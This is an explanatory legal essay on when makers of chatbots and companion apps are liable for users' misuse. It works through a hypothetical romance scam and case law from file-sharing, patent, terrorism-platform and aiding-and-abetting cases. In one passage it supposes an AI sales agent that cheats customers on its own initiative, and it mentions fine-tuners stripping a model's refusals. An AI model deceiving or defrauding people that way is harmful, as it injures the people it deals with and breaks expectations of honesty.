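# Developer liability for foreseeable misuse of conversational software: lessons from file-sharing, stalkerware and spyware cases

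## How a toolmaker can be liable for what a user does

Developer liability for misuse is a toolmaker's legal responsibility for harm that someone else does with the tool. Courts worked on the problem for decades before AI, in cases about guns, file-sharing programs and phone-monitoring apps. It now arises for conversational software, which produces or carries on written or spoken conversation and ranges from general chatbots to companion apps. Most such software is dual-use, meaning that it has both lawful and harmful uses, and often the same function serves both. For example, a novelist and a swindler can both use a program's ability to stay in character. Much of the law on the subject is tort law, which lets victims of civil wrongs claim compensation, though prosecutors and regulators have powers of their own.

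### A romance scam and the companies behind it

Suppose a man pays for a chat app that lets customers design a character. He creates a widowed engineer on an oil rig, pastes in the messages a woman sends him through a dating site, and sends her whatever the app writes. After four months, the engineer asks for money to pay a hospital bill, and the woman transfers her savings. The man spends the money before she learns that the engineer doesn't exist.

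She can sue the man, who committed fraud. But swindlers are hard to find and often have no money left, so her lawyer will look at the companies behind the app. The app's owner is the deployer, the business that offers a model to users in a product. The deployer got its model from a fine-tuner, someone who trains an existing model further to change its behaviour or fit it to a use. This fine-tuner trained the model on romantic conversations until it stopped breaking character. The fine-tuner had started with a general model with open weights, meaning the base developer, the company that trained it, published the model's numerical parameters for anyone to run and alter. A hosting company stores the files and serves the downloads.

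Real chains can be shorter or longer. A laboratory that runs its own chatbot is both base developer and deployer. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the lawyer Whittaker describes the chain used by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. That chain also includes the suppliers of training data. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan adds outside testing firms and cloud companies, and sees a compelling case for holding these companies liable too if their carelessness is bad enough.

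### Two routes to the maker

Secondary liability is liability for helping or encouraging a wrong that someone else commits. Here it requires both the man's fraud and a connection between the company and that fraud. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, recognises three such connections in section 876: acting with the wrongdoer under a common design, giving substantial assistance or encouragement to the wrong, and substantially assisting a harmful result while breaching a duty of one's own. Two forms of secondary liability matter most for software. Inducement means actively encouraging others to use a product for a wrong, while aiding and abetting means knowingly giving substantial help in order to make the wrong succeed. The app helped the fraud by writing the love letters, but the woman will usually struggle to show that anyone at the company knew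 about the fraud or wanted it to succeed.

Direct liability rests on the maker's own wrong, so she doesn't need that proof. One form is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, which an article in Lawfare divides into duty, breach, factual and proximate cause, and injury. Another is product liability, for instance for a design defect, meaning a flaw in the design of a whole product line. A third is breach of a statute that gives victims a right to sue, as California's law on companion chatbots does for certain injuries. Ramakrishnan argues that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law, because no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. A federal judge did treat the Character.AI companion app as a product, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over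 Teen's Suicide*, but only for claims about defects in the app, not for claims about its ideas or expressions. Companies may also invoke Section 230, the US statute that protects online services from liability for content supplied by others.

### The ladder of mental states

What a claimant must prove about the company's state of mind depends on the claim. Lawyers usually rank the possible mental states by how blameworthy they are. The plurality opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* lists four, from most to least blameworthy, and the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) defines each using the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute. The right-hand column below applies each mental state to the maker of the chat app.

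| Mental state | Meaning | The maker of the chat app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Wanting the result | Advertises on a forum for scammers and takes a share of the proceeds |
| Knowledge | Awareness that the result is practically certain, wanted or not | Gets a report from the dating site, confirms the scam and leaves the account running |
| Recklessness | Awareness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and taking it anyway | Sees its characters coax money out of testers, and launches without a fix |
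| Negligence | No awareness of a risk that a reasonable person would have seen | Never considers that customers might pass the messages off as their own |

The widest gap between levels of fault is between knowledge and recklessness. As The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* recounts, Justice Elena Kagan reasoned in *Borden* that reckless and negligent people show too little concern about a risk, while people who act purposely or knowingly make "a deliberate choice with full awareness of consequent harm." Aiding and abetting requires purpose or knowledge. For deceit, the civil wrong of lying to someone who then relies on the lie, recklessness about the truth can be enough. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a chatbot's false statements could make its developer liable for deceit in England only if the developer intended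 the false output, or was reckless about whether it was true, and also intended someone to believe it. An ordinary negligence claim requires only negligence, and in tort it also covers a company that noticed the risk and did too little about it.

The knowledge standard is hard to apply to software. A base developer with a hundred million users can be practically certain that some of them are swindlers without knowing which ones. Read literally, the definition of knowledge covers that developer. But if statistical certainty were enough, every bank, phone company and email provider would also be a knowing participant in fraud. How specific the knowledge must be is one of the main disputes in secondary liability cases.

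Strict liability applies regardless of the developer's state of mind. Hardly anyone would apply it to every misuse of a general model. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet and empties it. He thinks it highly implausible that the developer should be liable simply because its model made the theft possible. His deeper reason is that a general model produces large benefits for people who never pay the developer, so making the developer liable for all the harm would push it to withhold useful functions.

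### What foreseeability decides

Foreseeable misuse is a harmful use that a reasonable maker would expect, whether or not it wants it. In a negligence claim foreseeability does two main jobs, and the Florida Supreme Court warned in *McCain v. Florida Power Corporation* against merging them. One concerns duty, which is a question of law for the judge. The other concerns proximate cause, a question of fact that normally goes to the jury: is the harm close enough to the carelessness, or too remote? *Dorsey v. Reider*, another Florida case, quotes the key passage. For duty, the conduct must foreseeably create a general "zone of risk"; for causation, it must foreseeably and substantially cause the specific injury that occurred. (Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Negligence*, counts a third role, in deciding whether the defendant was careless at all.)

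In the scam, the general question is whether an app that writes in an invented person's voice puts the people who receive its messages at risk, and it plainly does. The specific question is whether the loss of this woman's savings is the kind of harm to expect, and it clearly is. If she had instead crashed her car on the way to confront the man, a jury might well find the injury too remote.

Foreseeability alone does not establish a duty of care, however. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, in a comment that Ramakrishnan quotes, gives the example of retail car and firearm sales. A seller can foresee that some buyers will drive badly or shoot people. Judges still decide on public policy grounds whether such claims reach a jury, and they have held that car dealers need not check whether a customer has a valid licence. A maker of dual-use software can likewise admit that misuse was predictable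 but deny a duty, which is its best argument at this stage.

The argument is stronger for the base developer than for the companies nearer the user. A narrow model has a limited range of uses, so its maker can anticipate the abuses. A general model has a vast range of uses, which in Ramakrishnan's view makes misuse harder to foresee and insure against. The computer scientist Andrew Ng goes further and argues that only specific applications, never base models, should give rise to liability. Ramakrishnan calls complete immunity "doctrinally and normatively indefensible", though he leaves the exact limits of liability for misuse open. The appeal to a vast range of uses is not very persuasive for romance fraud, because fraud is among the first abuses anyone would think of for a machine that writes fluent personal letters.

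The woman's bigger problem is that she lost only money. Ramakrishnan explains that American negligence law imposes no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss unless there is a contract, invited reliance or some other special relationship. Product liability has a similar limit, the economic loss rule. Negligence law also gives only patchy protection against emotional distress, the main injury in many harassment cases.

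Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty for models that themselves behave like fraudsters, such as a sales agent that cheats a customer on its own initiative. But he rejects a general duty to avoid enabling other people's fraud. He gives the example of a programmer who teaches a youth to code, and the youth then turns to online fraud. He argues that suits against the teacher should be rare, and perhaps possible only where the teacher had a very strong and particular reason to expect the crime. The romance scam seems closer to the teacher's case, because the man planned the lie and the app put it into words. The case would be harder if the app had invented the hospital bill itself.

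The American Law Institute, which writes the Restatements, will not fill this gap soon either. It is drafting principles on civil liability for AI, with Ramakrishnan as one of two lead drafters. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* describes a project limited to bodily injury and property damage, and the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows advisers still meeting over a draft in June 2026. Someone who has lost only savings therefore has more reason than an injured person to try secondary liability or a statute, or to hope that a regulator steps in.

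### When the user's crime breaks the chain

Even a careless company has two standard defences when someone else committed the crime, according to *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, an article in the *Tulane Law Review*. It can argue that it had no duty to take active steps to protect another person, or that the crime was a superseding cause of the harm. The no-duty defence is weaker if the company released the dangerous product. Law360 reported that the judge in the Character.AI case found, at an early stage, enough to support a duty because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public.

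A superseding cause is a later act, often someone else's crime, that cuts off the earlier party's liability. Older courts held that almost any crime did this. *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a model jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, reflects the modern rule. The company must prove that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that another person would be likely to exploit the situation it had created to commit the type of act that occurred. The maker of a persona app would find this hard to prove for romance fraud.

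Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second), which the instruction's notes quote, a crime cannot excuse careless conduct if the likelihood of that crime is what made the conduct careless. Otherwise, a company that skipped the checks meant to keep swindlers out would stop being liable once a swindler got in, which would make the duty worthless. The Restatement (Third) drops the word "superseding" but reaches much the same results, as H2O's *Proximate Cause* notes in an open legal casebook.

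The notes also cite a case in which someone threw a piece of concrete at a truck and the claimants blamed the design of its windshield. The appeal court held that the instruction made no sense there, since the thrower had not chosen the truck for its defective glass. The instruction better fits a man who picks a chat app because its characters never admit to being software, since he does exploit the design.

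English law starts from the presumption that a toolmaker is not liable for a user's crime. The UK taskforce's non-binding statement of July 2026 compares the AI developer to a knife manufacturer, who presumably knows that some buyers will stab people. Freshfields reports that the criminal's independent decision will generally break the chain of causation. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the exceptions: the AI was "obviously dangerous", or the company had the power to prevent the misuse and failed to use it when it should have. The more general the system, the more extreme the circumstances must be for its developer to be liable. American courts seem more open to such claims. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), a primer for RAND, concludes that most of them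 allow liability for negligently enabling foreseeable harm by a third party, though states may differ.

### What the maker said, built and knew

The same three kinds of evidence come up whichever route a claimant takes: the maker's statements, the product's design and the maker's knowledge. Statements in advertisements, user guides and internal messages bear mostly on purpose. If the chat app's website promised that nobody on a dating site would ever guess that software was involved, the company could hardly claim to be a neutral supplier of writing help. Design can also be evidence of purpose, since some features make little sense except for deceiving people. It also shows whether a safer alternative was available, such as a character that admits to being software when someone sincerely asks. The maker's knowledge, shown by complaints, test results and payment records, determines which of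 the intermediate levels of fault applies.

Each company in the chain leaves different evidence of what it knew. The fine-tuner may have advertised that its model never breaks character. The base developer may have said nothing about romance but may hold test results on how well its model deceives people. The host may know only a file name and a download count until somebody complains. Testing for abuse can also count against a company, because it produces documents that a claimant can later use. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of tort suits to discourage leading developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, so he wants regulation before release as well as liability after harm.

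## File-sharing software: the Grokster inducement rule and its narrowing in 2026

American courts learned to weigh a maker's words, design and knowledge largely in copyright cases. People who copy films and songs at home are too numerous to sue one by one, so studios and record companies sued the companies whose products made the copying possible. The person who makes the unlawful copy is the direct infringer. A company that helps can be liable for contributory infringement, a form of secondary liability. A company can also be vicariously liable if it profits directly from infringement and could stop it but doesn't.

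### The Betamax and substantial lawful use

Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, the first home video recorder, because people were using it to tape the studios' programmes from television. The law professor Ochoa (2026) recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the justices first voted 5–4 against Sony, but Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had second thoughts, and Sony won 5–4 in January 1984. Americans had bought about 800,000 recorders by the time of the trial and about 10 million by the time the case reached the Court.

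The Court held that Sony's general knowledge that some buyers would copy unlawfully did not make it liable. The Court borrowed a patent rule, the staple article of commerce doctrine, which protects the seller of an ordinary article that some buyers use to infringe a patent. The recorder needed only to be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", and the Court found such a use in taping a programme to watch it later. Some copyright owners, including the big sports leagues and the children's presenter Fred Rogers, did not object to this, and the Court considered it fair use even where the owner objected.

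The doctrine infers a seller's intent from the uses of the article sold. If the article's only use is infringement, a court can fairly presume that the seller wants infringement, and the public loses nothing if the sales stop. The sale alone does not show the seller's purpose if the article also has substantial lawful uses.

Courts have never made clear how much lawful use counts as substantial. When the Supreme Court returned to the subject in 2005, Justice Stephen Breyer argued that a lawful use must be plausible, not just theoretically possible, but that courts should allow for markets that have yet to develop. On this reading, the rule protects photocopiers, search engines and file-sharing programs, but not television descramblers, whose lawful uses are only theoretical. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wanted companies to produce more concrete evidence of lawful use. Breyer objected that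 inventors would then face expensive trials and have to guess how a judge would weigh their product's future. Two other justices joined each of them, and the remaining three took no position.

### Grokster and the evidence of purpose

That 2005 case was *MGM v. Grokster*. Napster, an earlier file-sharing service, had kept a central index of its users' songs and shut down after it could not comply with a court order to keep infringing files out. Grokster and StreamCast, the company behind Morpheus, tried to avoid the same outcome by giving away software that connected users' computers directly. They had no central index and no control over the software after users downloaded it.

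The opinion, which WIPO, the UN intellectual property agency, publishes in full, describes copying on a huge scale. Users had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the programs, and a statistician working for the film and music companies found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted works. Grokster and StreamCast conceded that most downloads were infringing, but the way they had built the software meant they could not tell who was copying what, or when. The lower courts ruled for the two software companies because the programs had lawful uses and the companies did not know of specific infringements at a time when they could have acted on that knowledge.

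The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice David Souter explained that *Sony* only stops courts from presuming a bad purpose from a product's design or sale, and does not require them to ignore evidence of purpose. The Court held that anyone "who distributes a device with the object of promoting its use to infringe" is liable for the infringement that results, if "clear expression or other affirmative steps taken to foster infringement" show that object. Knowing about infringement is not enough, and neither are ordinary business activities such as technical support and updates. The claimant must also prove that users actually infringed, which was easy here.

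Most of the evidence concerned Napster's customers. StreamCast gave away a program compatible with Napster's and used it to promote Morpheus to Napster users. In one draft advertisement, StreamCast asked where the users went "when the lights went off at Napster". An executive wrote that the company was ready to capture 32 million of them, and the chief technology officer said the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued" for the publicity. There was less evidence against Grokster. It had a name similar to Napster's, used codes in its website to steer people searching for Napster there, and promoted access to popular copyrighted music in its newsletter. Both companies also helped users who emailed questions about playing copyrighted films.

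Nobody established whether StreamCast had ever released the draft advertisements, but Souter thought it made no difference. In an inducement case, a message matters mainly as proof of what the company intended, and an unreleased draft can prove that.

The companies had also done nothing to filter out copyrighted files. StreamCast had turned down another firm's offer to help monitor infringement, and it blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring its network. The appeal court had considered all this irrelevant because the companies had no duty to police their users. Souter replied that it reinforced the other evidence of intent. In footnote 12, however, he wrote that if a product has substantial lawful uses and there is no other evidence of intent, a court cannot hold its maker liable merely for failing to take steps against infringement. Without that limit,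 every maker of dual-use equipment would in effect have a duty to build filters, and little would remain of the protection in *Sony*.

Breyer also gave a practical reason for caution about filters. The film companies said filtering was easy, several apparently disinterested computer scientists said it wasn't, and judges are badly placed to decide who is right.

Souter's last piece of evidence was how the companies made money. Both gave their software away and sold advertising that appeared on users' screens, so they earned more as people used the programs more, and most of that use was infringing. Many honest businesses rely on advertising, and Souter accepted that this evidence alone would not justify an inference of unlawful intent. The most important evidence in the case was the companies' appeal to Napster's customers, and the missing filters and advertising revenue were supporting evidence.

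### Cox and the end of liability for knowledge

After *Grokster*, copyright owners could still bring claims other than inducement. Since *Gershwin*, a 1971 appeal decision, lower courts had also held companies liable if they knew about infringement and materially contributed to it. By 2007 the federal appeal court for the western states was applying a version of this rule to online services. An operator was liable if it knew that specific infringing material was available on its system and could take simple measures against it, but continued to provide access to it.

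The Supreme Court appears to have abolished that kind of claim in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026. Cox provides internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Over roughly two years, an agent for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying an internet address from which someone had shared copyrighted files. Cox responded with warnings and temporary suspensions, and a subscriber could lose service altogether after 13 notices. It disconnected 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox maintained that its warnings had ended 98% of the infringement identified in the notices.

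A jury found Cox liable and awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, or just under $100,000 per work. The appeal court ordered a new trial on damages but upheld the finding of contributory infringement. It reasoned that the jury could infer intent because Cox kept serving known repeat infringers to keep their fees.

All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by pointing to "specific acts" of inducement or by showing that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had not promoted infringement, and its warnings counted in its favour even though it had disconnected few customers. Internet access also obviously has lawful uses. Cox was therefore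 not liable, however many notices it had received.

Ochoa points out that the word "only" is new. Earlier decisions had accepted inducement and the lack of lawful uses as ways to prove contributory infringement, but had not treated them as the only ways. He also thinks that Thomas neglected the difference between a product and a service. Sony had no further contact with customers after selling them a video recorder, whereas Cox had a continuing relationship with each subscriber and could end it when it learned something new.

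Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was wrong. She noted that *Grokster* had expressly left room for other kinds of fault-based liability from judge-made common law. Under the new rule, she wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who says his last provider cut him off for years of piracy. A 1998 statute protects internet providers from copyright claims if they have a reasonable policy for disconnecting repeat infringers. Sotomayor thought the majority had made that statute pointless, because few providers would bother with such a policy if they faced no liability anyway. Thomas answered that the statute creates defences and does not itself make anyone liable.

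Sotomayor would have asked whether Cox aided and abetted the infringement. A court can sometimes infer intent from sufficiently specific knowledge. Her example is someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it. Cox knew far less than that. A notice identified a connection, which might belong to a family, a university residence or a regional internet company with thousands of its own customers, and Cox could not find out who had copied the song.

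A company that hosts a chatbot often knows much more, because it can usually connect a conversation to an account and read what the user asked for. If someone reports that an account is producing pirated novels and the company confirms it from the logs, Sotomayor's test could well make the company liable for what the account does next, but Thomas's test, read literally, would not. The developer of an open-weights model is closer to Sony with its video recorders, since it normally doesn't know what people do with the model after downloading it.

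Opinion on the decision is divided. Band reports in *Cox v. Sony* (2026) that Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, accused the Court of ignoring decades of lower-court precedent and suggested that Congress might need to act. Ochoa would have preferred Sotomayor's approach, though he grants that the new rule is clear and should be fairly easy to apply. The law professors Cotropia and Gibson call the Court's direction "a welcome corrective for copyright law" in *Getting Online Copyright Right* (2026).

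### Hikma and the meaning of encouragement

After *Cox*, most claimants against a dual-use product need to prove inducement, so their cases depend heavily on what counts as encouragement. The Supreme Court took a strict view of this on 4 June 2026 in *Hikma v. Amarin*, a patent case about a heart drug. Amarin makes Vascepa, which regulators first approved for people with very high levels of fat in their blood. Amarin also held patents on a later use, reducing cardiovascular risk. Hikma obtained approval for a generic version with a "skinny label", which leaves out the patented use.

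Doctors can prescribe a generic drug for a use that its label omits. According to Fierce Pharma's *It's unanimous*, Amarin accused Hikma of encouraging this by calling its product "generic Vascepa" in press releases. A trial court dismissed the case in 2022, and an appeals court revived it two years later.

The appeal court had asked whether doctors could read Hikma's statements as instructions to infringe. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that test, as Cooley's *Hikma v. Amarin* (2026) explains. Amarin had to allege that Hikma took affirmative steps to encourage infringement, and statements that a reader could take as instructions were not enough. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hikma Pharmaceuticals v. Amarin Pharma* (2026) adds that the encouragement must be clear to the relevant audience. Omissions don't count either. Lerner David's *Supreme Court Clarifies Induced Infringement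 Standard and Reinforces Skinny-Label Protection* (2026) quotes the Court's contrast between "affirmative statements or actions" and "mere omissions, inactions or nonfeasance".

Cooley notes that the Court's decision left open whether encouragement can be implicit. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Protects ‘Skinny Label’ Generic Drug Pathway* (2026) called the ruling "pretty fact bound". Generic drug makers have an unusually good excuse, since federal law invites them to use skinny labels, while a software company that hints at illegal uses has none like it. Still, Mayer Brown expects the holding to matter for copyright claims, according to its *Supreme Court Holds That To State A Claim For Inducing Patent Infringement* (2026). That is likely, because Thomas had just tied the copyright rule to its patent counterpart.

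The timing of the dismissal may matter as much as the test. Amarin lost on its complaint, before it could obtain Hikma's internal documents through discovery. In *Grokster*, much of the most damaging evidence came from discovery, including the executive's email about 32 million users. A claimant who suspects a software company of encouraging wrongdoing now needs enough public material to describe that encouragement in the complaint, such as advertisements, staff posts or a leaked document.

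### Inducement claims against AI companies

Copyright owners had already begun bringing these claims against AI companies. In August 2024, in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, Judge William Orrick let a group of artists proceed with an inducement claim against Stability, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The artists relied partly on a boast by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. Orrick found it plausible that Stability had built the product in a way that facilitated infringement.

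This reasoning looks much weaker after the 2026 decisions. The chief executive was describing what the file could do, and he didn't invite anyone to copy a particular artist's picture. An inference from the design alone conflicts with *Sony*, because people also use image generators for birthday cards and product sketches. The artists have another argument that *Cox* doesn't affect. If the model contains copies of their pictures, a company that distributes it is infringing directly, and the artists don't need to prove what the company intended its users to do.

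Other claims relied on what the developers knew. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let The New York Times and other newspapers pursue contributory claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, on allegations that the companies knew or had reason to know that users were getting infringing text from the chatbots. In October 2025 Judge Eumi Lee let music publishers continue secondary claims against Anthropic over song lyrics. Both rulings came before *Cox* and decided only that the claims could proceed. A claim that relies on knowledge alone now has little chance. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) concludes that copyright owners will generally find it harder to hold AI companies liable for what their users do.

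Copyright owners may try other claims. Copyhype's *Pressing the Reset Button on Volitional Conduct* (2026) quotes the lawyer Aaron Moss, who expects the fight over AI outputs to move to direct infringement. That dispute is about who makes the copy. The owner of a photocopier can say that the customer made it by pressing the button. An AI company can make the same argument about the person who typed the prompt, but its argument is weaker because the photocopier's customer brings the original, while the AI system supplies nearly all of the text or picture.

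Vicarious liability also remains, and it requires neither knowledge nor intent. The appeal court found Cox not vicariously liable because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, and no evidence showed that they had signed up for the chance to infringe. Many chatbot companies also charge flat fees. A claimant would have a better case against an app whose customers sign up because it produces passable copies of a famous cartoonist's work.

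### Tailored models and training choices

A general model is almost impossible to describe as tailored to a wrong, because it has substantial lawful uses such as drafting letters, explaining tax forms and writing computer code. Misuse by thousands of people would not change this, because the test concerns what the product can do, not how most people use it. In *Grokster* the film companies wanted the Court to exclude products that people use "principally" for infringement, but the Court declined to take up the point.

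A fine-tuner has less protection here, since narrowing a model removes some of its lawful uses. But narrowness alone doesn't make a model tailored. The romance model in the dating-site scam example could also serve a novelist, or a lonely customer who knows the character is software. The argument that the model is tailored becomes stronger if the fine-tuner adds functions that only a deceiver needs, such as inventing a reason to cancel whenever the other person proposes a video call. Much would also depend on whether a court looked at the function, the app or the underlying model. *Cox* offers little guidance on this, because internet access is far from being tailored to infringement.

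The training itself could count as encouragement. Suppose the fine-tuner collects thousands of messages from successful scams, trains the model to imitate them and rewards it when a simulated victim agrees to pay. These are deliberate acts, unlike the missing filters in *Grokster*. Souter also considered deeds as well as words, and treated an unpublished advertisement as proof of purpose.

The objection is that training data cannot encourage customers who never see it, and *Hikma* requires encouragement that is clear to its audience. Under *Sony*, a court that treated training as part of the product's design also could not presume a bad purpose from that design alone, as long as the model had substantial lawful uses.

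The better view is probably that training records can prove what a company intended, but its dealings with customers must prove that it encouraged misuse. A slogan such as "never breaks character" is ambiguous because it could appeal to novelists as well as swindlers. The training records would show that the fine-tuner had swindlers in mind, but not that swindlers understood the slogan as addressed to them, and after *Hikma* a claimant may need to prove both. An advertisement on a forum for scammers would solve this problem because its readers would almost certainly understand that it was meant for them.

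The distinction between acts and omissions also matters for safeguards. Releasing a base model without training it to refuse dangerous requests is an omission, which is weak evidence of intent under footnote 12. A fine-tuner that removes a model's refusals to impersonate real people has taken an active step. If it then sells the model to people who complain that other models won't help them harass an ex-partner, its conduct resembles StreamCast's pursuit of Napster users, because it seeks out customers another company turned away and offers them what they could no longer get there.

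Grokster and StreamCast answered users' questions by email, and Souter treated those answers as evidence against them. Chatbots answer millions of questions. If a user asks how to pass off a copied novel as new and the chatbot explains, the reply looks like instruction in how to infringe, which *Grokster* lists among the active steps. But nobody at the company wrote or saw the reply, so it is poor evidence of the company's purpose unless the company trained the model to give that kind of help.

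### Why these rules don't decide fraud cases

These are all copyright and patent rules, and they do not bind courts in fraud or harassment cases. The woman who lost her savings to an invented engineer would not have to prove inducement or a tailored service. The company would certainly cite *Cox*, though, and argue that the same principle should protect it.

That argument is weaker than it may seem, because Thomas's reasons were specific to copyright. The Copyright Act does not mention secondary liability, Congress usually creates such liability expressly, and copyright is historically related to patent law. A state judge applying the common law of fraud has no comparable statute to defer to. *Cox* may not even extend to the rest of intellectual property law. The Supreme Court has held since 1982 that a supplier is liable for trademark infringement if it keeps supplying someone it "knows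 or has reason to know" is infringing. Ochoa finds this standard almost identical to the one the Court rejected in *Cox* and expects defendants to challenge it.

The inducement rule transfers more easily, because it did not begin as a special rule for copyright. In 1911 the Supreme Court held a film company liable for selling an unlicensed version of *Ben-Hur* that it had advertised to theatre owners for public showing. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes based the decision "on principles recognized in every part of the law". The rule has since appeared in consumer protection, in the Federal Trade Commission's case against the AI writing tool Rytr. A judge in a fraud case could reasonably accept that active encouragement is enough for liability without accepting that it is necessary. The usual claim for secondary liability in such a case is aiding and abetting. Sotomayor wanted to apply that doctrine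 to Cox, and the Court had already read it narrowly in cases about Twitter and gun makers.

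## Twitter, gun makers and sellers of fraud tools: when supply becomes aiding and abetting

Aiding and abetting is the general rule on helping with someone else's wrong. It exists in both criminal law and tort, and covers the getaway driver in a bank robbery as well as the company that knowingly supplies a swindler. A federal statute allows courts to punish anyone who aids a federal crime as if they had committed it. Civil law is less uniform. Most American states recognise some version of the Restatement's rule on substantial assistance, but since 1994 the Supreme Court has refused to read this liability into federal statutes that don't mention it. The woman who sent her savings to the invented engineer would therefore probably rely on state law.

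### The burglar's bookkeeper

American courts often begin their analysis of aiding and abetting with *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington. Bernard Welch, a burglar, killed Michael Halberstam, a doctor, during a break-in. The court held Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, liable for the killing, although she was not there and took no part in the burglaries. For years she had kept Welch's accounts and typed letters to the dealers who bought the stolen gold and silver, while the couple grew rich.

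The court drew three elements from earlier cases. The official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) lists them:

- The person who receives the help must commit a wrongful act that causes an injury.
- The helper must be generally aware, when helping, of playing a part in illegal or wrongful activity.
- The helper must knowingly and substantially assist the main wrong.

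To decide whether help is substantial, a court considers the nature of the wrong, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, the helper's relationship with the wrongdoer, the helper's state of mind and how long the help lasted. Hamilton's typing and bookkeeping were harmless in themselves, but she did them for a long time, for a man she lived with, and in circumstances that made it hard to miss that he was a burglar. She was liable for the killing as well as the thefts because a helper is also liable for other foreseeable wrongs connected with the one she assisted, and it was foreseeable that a burglar would encounter a resident and become violent.

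Criminal law requires more proof of intent. In a plea agreement with David Bukoski, who ran a paid service for knocking websites offline, the U.S. Department of Justice said it would have had to prove that he acted before the offence was complete, knowing that he was helping someone commit it and intending to do so. An employee who discovers a customer's fraud afterwards and keeps quiet has not aided that fraud, but may aid a later one by serving the customer again.

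### Twitter and the Istanbul attack

Early on 1 January 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google in the United States. They relied on a 2016 statute that lets victims of international terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets it "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". Congress had named *Halberstam* as the case for courts to follow.

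The family alleged that ISIS had used the three companies' platforms for years to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda, and that the companies knew this but removed too little of the material. They said the companies' recommendation algorithms showed it to the people most likely to be interested, and that the companies earned money from advertisements placed beside it. The family also alleged that Google had approved some ISIS videos for a scheme that shared advertising revenue with the uploaders.

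On 18 May 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. Justice Thomas, who later wrote *Cox*, accepted that the family had satisfied the first two elements, since ISIS had committed a wrong and the companies knew they were playing some role in its activities. The claim failed because the family had not shown that the companies knowingly gave substantial assistance. Thomas read *Halberstam* as requiring "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Courts weigh the helper's knowledge and the amount of help together, so weaker evidence of one requires stronger evidence of the other.

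The family had little evidence of either. The companies had treated ISIS much as they treated billions of other users, giving it no special service or encouragement, and their algorithms matched any content to any interested user. Nobody alleged that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack. The remaining complaint was that the companies had failed to remove ISIS, but Thomas found that a communications company has no duty to cut off customers when it discovers they are using its service illegally. He also objected that the family's theory would make the companies liable for every ISIS attack worldwide. On the revenue-sharing claim, the family had not said how much Google paid or what the videos contained.

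The wider concern, according to a passage quoted in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, is that a loose rule would make "ordinary merchants" liable for whatever customers did with their goods. This largely answers how specific a company's knowledge must be. A developer that knows only that some of its hundred million users are swindlers has not aided their frauds. But a claimant doesn't always have to connect the help to a particular crime. Thomas allowed that a company's help to a criminal enterprise could be so systematic and intentional that it aids everything the enterprise does, as Hamilton's did.

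The Court left other cases open too. SCOTUSblog reported that Justice Jackson joined the opinion but wrote separately to call it "narrow in important respects" and to warn that different allegations might lead to different results. Frost Brown Todd's *Supreme Court Defines Limits of Social Media Company Liability* notes that Thomas mentioned possible exceptions for companies that provide a routine service in an unusual way or sell something exceptionally dangerous. His example was *Direct Sales*, a 1943 case about a mail-order drug company that gave discounts for large orders and sold a small-town doctor enough morphine each month to last an ordinary practice for years. The Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy, a separate offence that requires an agreement, because a jury could infer the agreement from the sales.

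A chatbot company resembles Twitter in some ways, but its product gives a fraudster more help. Twitter carried messages that ISIS had written, whereas a chatbot writes the love letter that deceives the victim, which connects it much more closely to the wrong. This strengthens the claimant's argument that the company assisted the fraud, but not her argument that the company knew about it. If the software answers every customer in the same way and nobody at the company reads the letters, the company is about as indifferent to any one fraud as Twitter was to the nightclub attack.

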